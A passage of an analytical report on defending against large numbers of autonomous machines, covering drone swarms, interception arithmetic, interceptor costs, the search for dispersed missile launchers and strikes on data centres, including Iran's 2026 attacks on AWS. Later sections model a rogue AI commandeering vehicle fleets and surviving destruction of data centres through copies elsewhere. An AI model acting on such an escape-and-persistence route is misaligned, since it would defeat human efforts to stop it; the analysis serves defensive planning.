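These totals count drones shot down, but the Russian defence ministry did not say how many Ukraine had launched, so the interception rate is unknown. Moscow's mayor said about 600 drones had flown towards the city in the November raid, and that the defences downed 191 on the approach and most of the rest much farther away. Fires still broke out at four industrial sites in the southern town of Azov, and Ukraine hit the bridge to Crimea, though the Kremlin called the damage minor.

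Russia also varies the routes and heights of its drones and decoys. However, Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that Shaheds reassign targets among themselves after losses. Some decoys may relay radio signals during complex raids, which would be a step towards coordination.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was closer to a timed salvo than to a swarm. After 18 months of preparation, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 FPV drones it had secretly positioned deep inside Russia. Militarnyi points out that the planners coordinated the drones, which did not act as a collective.

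True swarms were much smaller. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. In one night attack, three drones worked together to strike a Russian position. In such attacks, one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, and the others decide for themselves when to drop their bombs. Units usually used three drones, but some had launched eight. Tests had reached 25, and Swarmer was preparing to test 100. Almost a year later, Militarnyi still described combat use as small-scale and judged that neither side had true swarms in large numbers.

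Communication is one obstacle to larger swarms. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. If every drone had to communicate directly with every other, n drones would need n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 3 for three drones, 300 for 25 and 4,950 for 100. Designers can avoid much of this load by having each drone send data only to its neighbours, but then no drone has complete information.

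Fink and Westlake (2026) give a much larger figure in *NATO Drones*, writing that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help to develop such systems. They do not say how many of the missions involved several drones coordinating, so the figure is good evidence that the software works under jamming, but not that Ukraine had flown 100,000 swarm attacks.

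### How much people still decided

In Swarmer's system, a person chooses the area to search and orders the attack. Fink and Westlake say that the operator also confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Cherevko's account leaves open whether the operator approves each target or gives one order in advance that covers whatever the scouting drone finds. A drone working under an advance order could attack the wrong thing before anyone had looked at it. The software reduced the staff needed from nine operators to a planner, a navigator and one operator.

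People chose the target more precisely in a test by the American company Auterion. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes how an operator on a Maryland farm picked five points on a video image of an old British tank and pressed one button. Five small drones then flew the last 200 metres without him, each following its own point, and hit the tank with chalk charges.

Other groups of drones carry cargo. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS along routes that software plans to prevent collisions. One operator monitors the group and takes manual control of each drone only in the final minutes. A battalion that adopted the system doubled its deliveries within a month, although the ministry does not say how much of the increase came from flying more drones.

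Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose eventual goal was for one pilot to steer 250 drones through a mock city.

By late 2026, people still generally chose where the drones went and what they attacked, while the drones increasingly handled routes, timing and the division of work. Jamming the operator's link may prevent an attack if it happens before the operator gives the last order, but may achieve nothing afterwards. Cherevko notes that Swarmer's drones are harder to jam because they coordinate over short distances.

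### Running out of time or shots

Saturation is the point at which attackers arrive faster than a defence can engage them. It depends on how long the attackers stay within range, how long each engagement takes and how many engagements the defence can handle at once. A separate limit is magazine depth, the number of shots available before reloading. If a group arrives all together, the greatest number of engagements is roughly

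E = the smaller of M and cT / t

where M is the magazine depth, c is the number of simultaneous engagements, T is the time the attackers spend within range, and t is the time one engagement takes.

Suppose a battery has a range of 10 kilometres, needs 20 seconds per engagement, handles two at once and holds 14 shots. An ordinary Shahed flying straight at it at 185 km/h is in range for 195 seconds. The battery has time for 18 complete engagements but runs out after 14 shots. A jet-powered drone at 600 km/h is in range for 60 seconds, which allows only six engagements.

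If 20 drones arrive together and nine shots in ten succeed, the battery would stop about 13 of the slow drones (63%) or five of the jets (27%). A weapon's success rate against single targets can therefore be a very poor guide to its interception rate against a group, even though its accuracy is unchanged. If the jets arrived a minute apart, the crew could engage each one, and the magazine would again be the limit.

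The size of a raid is therefore a poor measure of saturation without its timing. If Russia's 1,336 drones had arrived evenly over ten hours and 16 regions, each region would have faced one about every seven minutes. In practice, drones bunch around their targets, so some batteries must have had far more drones to engage than others. Fifty drones that reach one power station in the same minute could be harder to stop than 1,000 spread across a country all night.

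Defenders also waste shots if they don't coordinate. If ten crews each chose at random among ten drones, they would engage only six or seven on average, because some crews would pick the same drone. Researchers have therefore worked on software that assigns targets. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a program trained in simulation to decide which drone each weapon should engage. In the simulation, firing delays and slow-turning weapons make it impossible to protect everything. The simulated drones follow fixed paths and do not adapt, so they are easier to defend against than a true swarm.

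Assigning defenders to attackers effectively depends on good sensing. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports another simulation, in which defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers when they had perfect information and 85.6% when they did not. Each figure is an average over 5,000 runs. The simulation counted an interception whenever a defender came close enough to an attacker, so it did not account for defenders that got close but missed.

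Defenders in real wars often have few shots ready to fire. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* reports that a British Typhoon fighter could carry 14 guided rockets in addition to its usual missiles, a large improvement on the missiles alone. National stockpiles are also limited, and factories replenish them slowly. Wouters cites estimates that the United States used 30% to 40% of its THAAD and Patriot PAC-3 interceptors in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. At that pace, the whole stock would have lasted 10 to 13 days.

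Major General Sean Gainey, then head of the US counter-drone office, said in 2023 that against large numbers of drones "you won't have enough interceptors", and that armies would also need jamming, microwaves and guns. Reusable interceptors are another way to save ammunition. In a February 2026 demonstration by Raytheon, its Coyote Block 3 interceptor defeated several swarms in an Army exercise and could then be used again, because it disables drones without destroying itself.

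### Hughes's salvo model

Naval analysts faced a similar problem when missiles replaced guns. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, describes two fleets, A and B, that fire their missiles at each other in a single exchange:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

- A and B are the numbers of ships in each fleet before the exchange.
- ΔA and ΔB are the numbers of ships that each fleet loses, meaning ships put out of action, whether or not they sink.
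- α and β are the numbers of well-aimed missiles that each ship in fleets A and B fires.
- a₃ and b₃ are the numbers of incoming missiles that each ship in fleets A and B can destroy.
- a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of hits needed to put one ship in fleets A and B out of action.

The numerator of each fraction is the number of missiles fired minus the number destroyed. If it is zero or less, the fleet under attack loses no ships. A fleet also cannot lose more ships than it has.

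Each attack drone acts as a single missile, so the first equation also fits a drone attack if A is the number of drones and α is 1. Suppose five batteries can each destroy ten drones and each take two hits to disable. Fifty drones would do no damage. If sixty attack, only 20% more, ten get through, and their ten hits are enough to disable all five batteries.

Hughes concluded that a fleet can match an enemy with twice as many ships only if each of its own ships has twice the striking power, twice the defensive firepower and twice the ability to absorb hits. By the same reasoning, large numbers of cheap drones are better than a few excellent ones, as long as the cheap ones can reach the target.

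The collapse is sudden partly because the simple model assumes that each defender destroys its full quota before any attacker gets through. Real defences miss some attackers even in small raids. On the night of Ukraine's record attack, Russia launched only 158 drones at Ukraine, which stopped 131 of them and recorded impacts at 19 locations.

Hughes also warned against using the model to predict battles. He cited a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, which found that simple equations could reproduce historical naval battles once the analyst knew which ships had fired, when, and how often they hit. Without those facts, even a complex model had almost no predictive power. The equations can show which quantities matter, but they would be a poor way to forecast what a particular swarm would do to a particular city.

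### The arithmetic of leakers

Even a defence with plenty of time and ammunition will miss some attackers. If it stops each machine with probability K, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of W machines gets through is

P(no leakers) = K^W

If a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each machine, its chance of stopping all six in a small attack is about 53%. The calculation is the same as for the six steps of the takedown chain, with machines in place of steps. The chance of stopping all of a hundred machines is about 0.003%, or one in 38,000.

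More shots help. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the chance of stopping one target with n independent shots as 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ, where k is the chance that a single shot succeeds. With k at 90%, the results are:

| Shots at each machine | Chance of stopping each machine | No leakers among 6 | No leakers among 100 | Average leakers among 100 |
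|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 53% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 94% | 37% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Firing two shots at each of a hundred machines takes 200 interceptors. A defender who fires once, looks at the result and fires again only at the survivors needs about 110. But checking which shots missed takes time, which the defender may not have against fast machines.

The table overstates the defence's chances because it treats every shot as independent. Wilkening separates out common-cause failures, such as never detecting a target or mistaking it for a decoy. If the radar had a 2% chance of missing each machine, the chance of stopping all hundred would be only 13% even with unlimited ammunition, because the defence cannot shoot at machines it has not detected. With two shots at each detected machine, the chance would be about 5%.

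Failures can also affect many machines together. Suppose a defence faces raids of a hundred machines and stops all of them on nine nights out of ten, but none on the tenth, when its radar breaks down. Its average interception rate is still 90%, but its chance of stopping an entire raid is also 90%, compared with 0.003% if each interception succeeded or failed independently. A defence that let about ten machines through every night would have the same average rate but call for very different preparations.

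The estimated probability that a single shot succeeds may be wrong. Wilkening reports that Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War apparently succeeded 9% to 25% of the time, or possibly less, which was much worse than the original estimates. Poor construction had made Iraqi missiles break up and swerve as they fell. At 25% per shot, four independent shots would stop a target only 68% of the time.

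### What each shot costs

A defence that can stop every attacker may still run out of money. The cost exchange compares what a defender spends to stop a machine with what the attacker spent to build it. Most estimates put a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, although Inside Unmanned Systems notes that Russian versions may cost more. The ratios below use the midpoint, $35,000. The Patriot price comes from Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*. Prices for the AMRAAM air-to-air missile and the APKWS guided rocket come from Inside Unmanned Systems, and the rest come from Wouters.

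| Weapon | Approximate price per shot | Price compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 114 times |
| AMRAAM missile | $1 million | 29 times |
| Coyote Block 2 interceptor | $120,000 | 3.4 times |
| APKWS guided rocket | $35,000 | the same |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.43 times |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,100 | 0.06 times |

For $100 million, an attacker could buy about 2,860 Shaheds. For the same sum, a defender could buy 100 AMRAAMs or more than 47,000 Stings. Interceptor drones can therefore miss quite often and still cost less than the drones they destroy. If a Sting succeeds 60% of the time, the average cost of destroying a drone is $3,500, a tenth of the price of a Shahed. If half the targets are decoys that the defender cannot tell apart from armed drones, the cost per armed drone destroyed doubles to $7,000, a fifth of the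 Shahed's price.

This change explains why richer countries wanted interceptor drones. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon was trying to buy Ukrainian interceptors costing about $1,000 each, after the United States and its allies had used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days.

The advantage is smaller against jets, which can outrun most interceptor drones. A Ukrainian charity cited in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) says that stopping one jet-powered Geran costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, and that only cheap interceptors keep the defence affordable. The price of an interceptor also excludes the radar that finds the target and the person who flies the drone. Olena Kryzhanivska, an analyst quoted by Inside Unmanned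 Systems, says that Ukraine has too few pilots trained to fly interceptors at around 300 km/h. More autonomy in the interceptors could ease that shortage.

Firing a $1 million missile at a much cheaper machine can still be the right decision if it saves a billion-dollar radar or an apartment block full of people. The cost ratio matters most in a long campaign, where the side that spends 29 times as much on each exchange will probably have to stop first. In a single emergency, the defender's budget matters less than how many suitable weapons are already loaded and nearby.

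### When somebody replaces the losses

A defence may destroy most of the machines again and again without ever getting rid of them. Suppose a factory builds b machines in each period, and attacks then destroy a fraction k of all the machines in existence. If N machines survived the previous period, the number that survive this one is

(N + b)(1 − k)

The stock stops changing when this equals N, which happens at

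N = b(1 − k) / k

If 1,000 machines are built each period and 80% of the total are then destroyed, the number remaining settles at 250, whatever the initial number. Starting from 10,000 machines, 2,200 remain after the first period, then 640, 328 and about 266. Starting from none, the numbers are 200, 240 and 248. Destroying 90% each period lowers the settled number to 111, and getting it below one requires destroying more than 99.9%.

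Stopping production has a much larger effect. If the factory closes when 250 machines remain, and attacks still destroy 80% in each period, the expected number falls to 50, then 10, then 2, then below 1. If defenders can find the factories, this is a reason to attack them as well as the machines.

The model fits machines that can survive and act again, such as ground robots or reusable drones, but not Shaheds, which destroy themselves on impact. The model also assumes that the defence destroys the same fraction of machines however many there are, which saturation makes unlikely. If the defence could destroy at most 800 machines per period while the factory built 1,000, the stock would grow by 200 every period instead of settling at 250.

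### When one leaker is too many

After the November raid the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia's air defences worked very effectively but that "no system in the world can provide a 100% guarantee". He had an obvious reason to excuse the damage, but his point is sound. Even at Ukraine's best interception rate of 2026, about 95%, a defence would have only a 0.6% chance of stopping all of a hundred drones.

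Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one leaker can do. Five Shaheds out of a hundred can kill people and wreck several buildings, but a country can usually repair the damage and keep fighting, and stopping the other 95 saves many lives. If each machine carried a nuclear warhead, five leakers could destroy five cities. Wilkening measured missile defences by their chance of stopping every warhead because the debate at the time was largely about weapons of mass destruction. He suggested that a defence for allied cities might need an even chance of stopping every missile in a war against an arsenal of 50 to 200. To achieve that, it would have to stop each missile with a probability of 98.6% to 99.7%.

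An interception rate that counts as a success in a war can therefore be too low to guarantee safety. If each autonomous machine can do only local damage, destroying nine in ten is well worth attempting, and cheap interceptors make it affordable. If a single survivor could cause a catastrophe, a defender facing a hundred machines would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.9% to have even a 90% chance of preventing it.

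## Dispersal: machines that have to be found first

The swarm calculations assume that the defender can see every attacker. Before an attack, when the machines are sitting still in hundreds of places, the defender may not know where any of them are.

Dispersal, or spreading machines over many places, often goes with concealment and mobility, but an owner can use each without the others. The parked cars in a city are dispersed, though nobody has hidden them. A lone submarine is concealed and mobile without being dispersed. Dispersal adds places that a searcher has to find, concealment makes the searcher more likely to look straight at a machine and miss it, and mobility makes old sightings useless.

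Dispersal makes a machine harder to find, not tougher. A mobile missile launcher is a large lorry, and almost any bomb that hits it will wreck it. The weak step in the takedown chain is finding the launcher, and a bigger bomb helps very little with that.

Germany made this switch during the Second World War. Allied aircraft photographed 96 launch sites for V-1 flying bombs in France and bombed them so thoroughly that Germany used no more than two, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous military writer secretaryrofdefenserock. Germany then built small, camouflaged sites that needed little construction. The Allies bombed those heavily too, but the Germans still averaged just over 80 launches a day in the summer of 1944. Kipphut (2003) concludes in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* that the launches stopped only when ground troops overran the sites.

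### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired the first of at least 88 Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain on 18 January 1991, just after a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq. The missiles were inaccurate, but coalition leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that their Arab allies would then leave the coalition. Coalition aircraft had already attacked the fixed launch sites in western Iraq, but Iraq fired all the missiles from mobile launchers that it had dispersed before the war.

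The coalition did not know how many launchers it was looking for. Kipphut gives pre-war estimates of 12 to 22 and a post-war figure of 36. Rosenau (2001), in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, gives 36 as the estimate at the start of the war and adds that the Pentagon later thought it too low. If Kipphut's figures are right, an air force that trusted the highest pre-war estimate would have stopped looking after destroying 22 launchers, with 14 remaining.

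Western Iraq covers about 29,000 square miles, and the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, saw little point in sending troops there to look for "nine, maybe ten trucks". The launcher crews hid in gullies and under road bridges, and put out convincing decoys. They had also cut their time to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to under 30.

Coalition aircraft therefore circled over the launch areas, hoping to catch launchers just after they fired. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, which left an aircraft 78 square miles to search. If a machine moves at speed v for a time t in an unknown direction, the search area is

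A = πv²t²

so it grows with the square of the delay. When British special forces on the ground found a target, the bombs took 50 minutes or more to arrive. A launcher that kept moving at the same speed could by then have been anywhere in about 1,960 square miles, 25 times the area. The real areas were smaller, because a lorry carrying a missile can't drive in every direction, but the effect of delay is similar.

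Pilots had 42 sightings during the war but were able to release weapons after only eight of them. Rosenau writes that they saw launchers, whereas secretaryrofdefenserock writes that they saw launches. Sightings of launches would help explain the low number, because at night pilots could see a launch from 30 miles away but not the vehicle beneath it. Planners should have expected this difficulty after a prewar test, in which the aircraft they later used had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher even with precise coordinates, and almost no chance if its missile was lying flat.

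Only about 220 (15%) of the coalition's 1,460 strikes on Scud-related targets were against launchers in the open. Aircrews and special forces claimed some 100 kills, but Kipphut found no technical evidence of any, and most of the wrecks seem to have been decoys, fuel tankers and other vehicles. United Nations inspectors later found up to 19 launchers in Iraq, though that count may include parts. That leaves 17 of the 36 launchers unaccounted for, which is weak evidence of 17 kills, because both totals are uncertain and Iraq may have hidden some launchers from the inspectors.

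The hunt may still have slowed the launch crews. Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day afterwards, although the rate rose again at the end. Rosenau points out that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at about the same rate, even though special forces searched only the area facing Israel. This is evidence against the ground teams having slowed the launches, but the aircraft may have done so, since they patrolled both areas. The hunt probably destroyed very few launchers, but it met its political aim of keeping Israel out of the war, partly because Israel could see how hard its allies were trying.

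### Drones in lorries

Ukraine used dispersal to get weapons past a defence in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. According to American University (2025), Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia in parts and reassembled them there. They chose lorries that would look like ordinary warehouse traffic in satellite images. Digital Today reports that operators activated the drones over Russia's own mobile phone network and that the farthest base was about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine.

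Ukraine probably destroyed fewer aircraft than it reported. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* claims 41 destroyed aircraft at four airfields. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 in footage from the drones, or 37% to 56% of the claim. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists a fifth target, a base where the attack failed because munitions exploded on the way.

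Even the lower figure is a serious loss of bombers to small, cheap drones. For months, Russia could have stopped a whole group of them by searching the right lorry, but it had very little time once they were in the air near the runways. It could also have cut mobile service around the bases if it had known what was coming. But the drones stayed hidden only because the people who smuggled, assembled and drove them did too. A machine without human helpers would have much more difficulty getting that far unnoticed.

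### Iran's launchers in 2026

Iran dispersed, hid and moved its missile launchers during its war with the United States and Israel. It kept many in mountain tunnels, and The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes others in barns and thickets and under bridges. An Israeli drone operator interviewed in JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force’s hunt for Iran’s launchers* said a launcher fired within minutes of leaving its tunnel.

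Israel had much better tools than the coalition of 1991. Its armed drones circled for hours over possible launch sites to attack anything that came out, while fighters bombed tunnel entrances, factories and fuel depots. CEPA, a Washington think tank, called Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran arguably the first to hit mobile launchers successfully at scale, and thought that 2026 was going the same way. Dozens of official videos support this, though armies choose which videos to release. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* describes an American video in which the disguise failed. Drones sometimes missed launchers they had found. On one drone operator's first mission of the war, two drones missed a total of three times while missiles stood ready to fire.

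Nobody has settled how many launchers survived. A senior Israeli official, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, said Israel had destroyed or disabled 260 to 290 of an estimated 410 to 440 launchers, or 59% to 71%. The table adds figures from JNS and from The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). The April estimates come from Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN and from Ynet's *US intelligence*. The May estimate comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026).

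| Time in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Iranian launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israeli military | about two-thirds destroyed, little changed after a week of heavy strikes |
| First 24 days of the war | Israeli Air Force | about 335 out of use, or roughly 70% of launch capacity |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half intact, possibly including buried ones |
| Early April | Israeli officials | about 25% operational, excluding buried ones |
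| Early May | US intelligence | about 75% of mobile launchers remaining |

If Iran began with 410 to 440 launchers and lost the use of 335, it had 75 to 105 left after 24 days. Three-quarters of the same total is 308 to 330, so about 230 launchers would have come back into use within about six weeks, or never have been out of use. Part of the gap is probably a matter of definition, because a launcher behind a blocked tunnel is out of action only until somebody digs it out. A US official said that Iran had reopened almost all its underground stores. The two countries may also have started from different totals.

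Wartime claims of damage to hidden targets have a poor record, which is a reason to give more weight to the later, lower estimates. For example, NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour in the 1999 Kosovo war, but its own analysts afterwards found fewer than 20 wrecked Serbian tanks.

The missiles were at least as hard to count. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), US intelligence estimated in November that 1,500 to 2,500 remained, but had low confidence in that range because missiles are difficult to track. Iran had roughly 2,500 before the war, so the top of the range is about equal to the entire prewar stock. "We will never get to zero launches," a navigator on one of the Israeli crews told JNS.

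### How searchers detect small machines

Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS*, a trade-press survey that relies largely on manufacturers, covers four ways to detect a drone:

- Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. It can scan a wide area, but it may confuse a small drone with a bird, and its own transmissions reveal where it is.
- Radio receivers listen for signals between a drone and its operator. One company says that its library of signals can identify about 500 drone models.
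- Microphones pick up the noise of motors and propellers.
- Cameras help to identify what another sensor has noticed, provided nothing blocks the view.

The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. A drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much energy as a larger one is therefore detectable at only half the distance, which leaves less time to respond.

Radio detection has been the most common way to find drones, and it can also lead a searcher to the operator. It doesn't work on a machine that sends no radio signal. Fibre-optic drones already send none, and neither would a drone that flew entirely by its own sensors. If four detection methods, including radio, each independently detect half of all drones, together they miss about 6%. Without radio, the other three miss 12.5%, twice as many.

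Real sensors are less independent than that. A drone switched off in a shed makes no noise and sends no signal, and the walls block radar and cameras, so all four methods fail together. These methods are much better at detecting active machines than stored ones. To find stored machines, searchers depend more on informants, intercepted messages and satellite images.

### How many sweeps a search takes

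Suppose that N₀ machines are hidden and each sweep finds and destroys a fraction p of those that remain. After n sweeps the expected number left is

N = N₀(1 − p)ⁿ

If each sweep finds half of the remaining machines, 1,000 machines fall to 500, then 250, and to about one after ten sweeps. The table gives the number of sweeps needed at other find rates. Its last column shows where the number of machines settles if the owner adds 50 new ones before every sweep.

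| Share found in each sweep | Sweeps to get from 1,000 to about one | Number left in the long run with 50 new machines per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 |
| 20% | 31 | 200 |
| 10% | 66 | 450 |

Fifty new machines per sweep is realistic for missiles if a sweep takes a month. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) cites a Western official who said Iran was making up to 50 a month in November, about half its pre-war rate, even though its largest missile plants were still out of action. Drones are even easier to build. A US official told The Washington Post, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Iran could build them in small warehouses.

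Even without new production, ten sweeps at 50% leave about one of the 1,000 machines on average, and the chance that none is left is only 38%. Raising that chance to 99% takes 17 sweeps. The searchers also don't know the original number, so a sweep that finds nothing may mean that they have finished or that they are looking in the wrong places.

The formula is also optimistic in assuming that every machine is equally easy to find. Suppose each sweep finds 55% of 900 ordinary machines but only 5% of 100 well-hidden ones. The first sweep finds 500 of the 1,000, as before, but after ten sweeps about 60 machines remain, nearly all of them well hidden. Searchers who judged their progress by the first few sweeps would badly overestimate it. Machines that move into areas already searched have a similar effect.

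### What gives a hidden machine away

Dispersed machines still need energy, instructions and supplies, and each can reveal them. A launcher has to come out to fire. If every trip outside carries a 20% chance of destruction, only 11% of launchers survive ten trips. The owner can preserve more launchers by sending them out less often, but then they do less harm. Searchers can exploit a launcher's need to come out without knowing where it is. The United States mined roads leading out of suspected Iranian missile sites, according to a Bellingcat investigation that secretaryrofdefenserock describes. The coalition had done much the same in Iraq.

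This problem is worse for small electric machines because they must recharge often. A searcher can watch the places where they could recharge, as the Israeli drones watched tunnel entrances. A machine can avoid the problem by switching itself off, but only while it stays inactive.

A machine that doesn't need to communicate can avoid revealing its position through signals. Iraqi missile crews avoided sending signals that might expose them before launch. They also kept firing after air attacks had effectively destroyed Iraq's command system, because they could operate without instructions. An autonomous machine could have the same advantage. The drones of Operation Spiderweb did not, because they needed the mobile network during the attack.

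Machines are easier to find when they need a lot of supplies. During the Vietnam War, by one estimate that Rosenau cites, North Vietnam's forces in the south needed as few as 15 lorry-loads of supplies a day. American aircraft flew up to 450 missions a day against the supply route but could not stop that many lorries from getting through. Robots that depended on regular deliveries of specialised parts would be much easier to trace than an army that needed so little.

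### Finding one compromised machine among many

Delivery drones, cars and household robots are dispersed, but their owners know where they are, and the manufacturer may too. If an attacker or a rogue AI took control of some of them, the difficulty would be telling those machines from harmless ones of the same model, which look and sound alike and may send the same radio signals.

Such fleets can be much larger than the 117 drones used in Operation Spiderweb. Justin MacLaurin, who runs the sensor company Digital Force Technologies, compared that number with the 12,000 used in Chinese light shows, and told Inside Unmanned Systems that turning a show into a weapon would take only "a simple programming difference". He sells equipment for this problem and probably makes the step sound too easy, as show drones carry lights instead of explosives. But his example shows how little a defender could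 learn from watching, since the 12,000 drones would look the same until some of them left the display.

Even a very good test produces many false alarms when compromised machines are rare. If 1,000 cars in a fleet of a million were compromised, a test that flagged 99% of the compromised cars and 1% of the others would flag 990 compromised cars and 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9% of the flagged cars would be compromised. Destroying every flagged car would wreck about ten harmless cars for each compromised one and still miss ten compromised cars. The Scud hunters also hit harmless vehicles, on a smaller scale, when they bombed fuel lorries on the road to Jordan.

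A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the share from 9% to about 91%, but would miss another ten compromised cars. However, the tests would be far from independent if both relied on reports from the car's own software. An inspector could avoid this by examining the hardware directly, but that is slow for a million cars.

The alternative is to stop the whole fleet, which makes identification unnecessary. A manufacturer might do this with a single command, but that is an ordinary control and may be the one that has failed. Stopping the fleet by force would mean disabling a million machines one at a time, among people who rely on them. The same task would arise if every car ran the same flawed software, since all of them would be suspect.

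## Striking the computers that run the machines

If a million suspect cars all took their instructions from one data centre, a single strike on it could replace a million separate attacks. This would work only if the cars could not drive without the data centre and no other data centre could take over.

### Remote computers, on-board computers and software without a body

A machine steered by a data centre sends its camera images and other readings over a control link and receives instructions in return. Software has replaced the human pilot, but the machine still depends on the link. Destroying the data centre therefore has much the same effect as jamming every link at once, and each machine then does whatever it was programmed to do when it loses its link.

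Delay limits what a distant computer can control. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and 60 metres if the connection drops for two seconds. Designers of fast machines therefore have a strong reason to put steering and braking on board, even if a data centre plans the routes. If the data centre were destroyed, such a car could still finish its current trip but would get no new ones. Destroying it would be less effective against an armed drone that already has a target, because the drone could still carry out its attack.

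Striking a data centre may have no effect on a machine that carries its whole AI model on board. It could even make the machine harder to stop, because the manufacturer may send its stop command through that data centre.

Some AI systems, such as software agents, have no body and act through computers, for example by writing code, sending messages or using online accounts. The model behind a software agent is a large file of numbers that needs powerful chips to run but can be kept on ordinary storage. Destroying a data centre stops only the copies running there, and a copy stored elsewhere can still be run on other suitable computers.

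Reducing such an AI's computing power is therefore much easier than eliminating it. Suppose an AI has a copy in each of 20 data centres, with its computing power divided equally among them, and each strike has an independent 90% chance of success. Attackers who strike all 20 will destroy 18 on average, removing about 90% of the computing power, but they have only a 12% chance of destroying every copy. Losing 90% could still matter a great deal if the AI needs that much computing power to do serious harm, but the attackers have probably failed if one small copy can do such harm.

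### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 are a real case. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and storage to other organisations. It divides its data centres into regions, and each region into availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones are physically separate so that they can back one another up after a fire or power cut. Customers must arrange any backups farther away themselves.

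At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the three zones of AWS's UAE region and started a fire. According to AWS's status page, quoted by 404 Media, the fire service shut off both the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire. This was another common-cause failure, because firefighters needed all electricity to the building cut, including the generators meant to cover a power cut.

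Customers also reported failures in a second UAE zone that day. AWS did not confirm an attack until late on 2 March, when it announced that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. The company described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, further damage from water used to fight fires (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS already expected a "prolonged" recovery. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

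The UAE region had lost two of its three zones at once, which TeleGeography calls unprecedented. Standard recovery plans assumed that other zones would survive. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, at least two would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. Assuming independence is reasonable for faulty wiring, but not for an enemy who chooses which zones to hit.

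Even a surviving zone can help only if it has spare computers. If a region has n equally large zones and loses k of them, the rest can carry the full load only if every zone was previously using no more than a fraction

(n − k) / n

of its capacity. With three zones, that is two-thirds if one fails and one-third if two fail. Few businesses would want to pay for computers that stand idle two-thirds of the time. AI services may find it particularly hard to move, because they need chips that are in short supply. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is.

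### Moving out, and six months of repairs

According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status log, AWS told customers to start replacement systems in an unaffected zone or another region, and to copy their data out of the region if they could. Customers with recent backups abroad could restart there, but those whose only copy was in a damaged building had to wait for AWS to recover it.

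w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, linked to drone activity. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone failed in April and the whole Bahrain region went offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran had an obvious interest in exaggerating, but AWS's later announcement shows that the damage was severe, whichever attack caused it.

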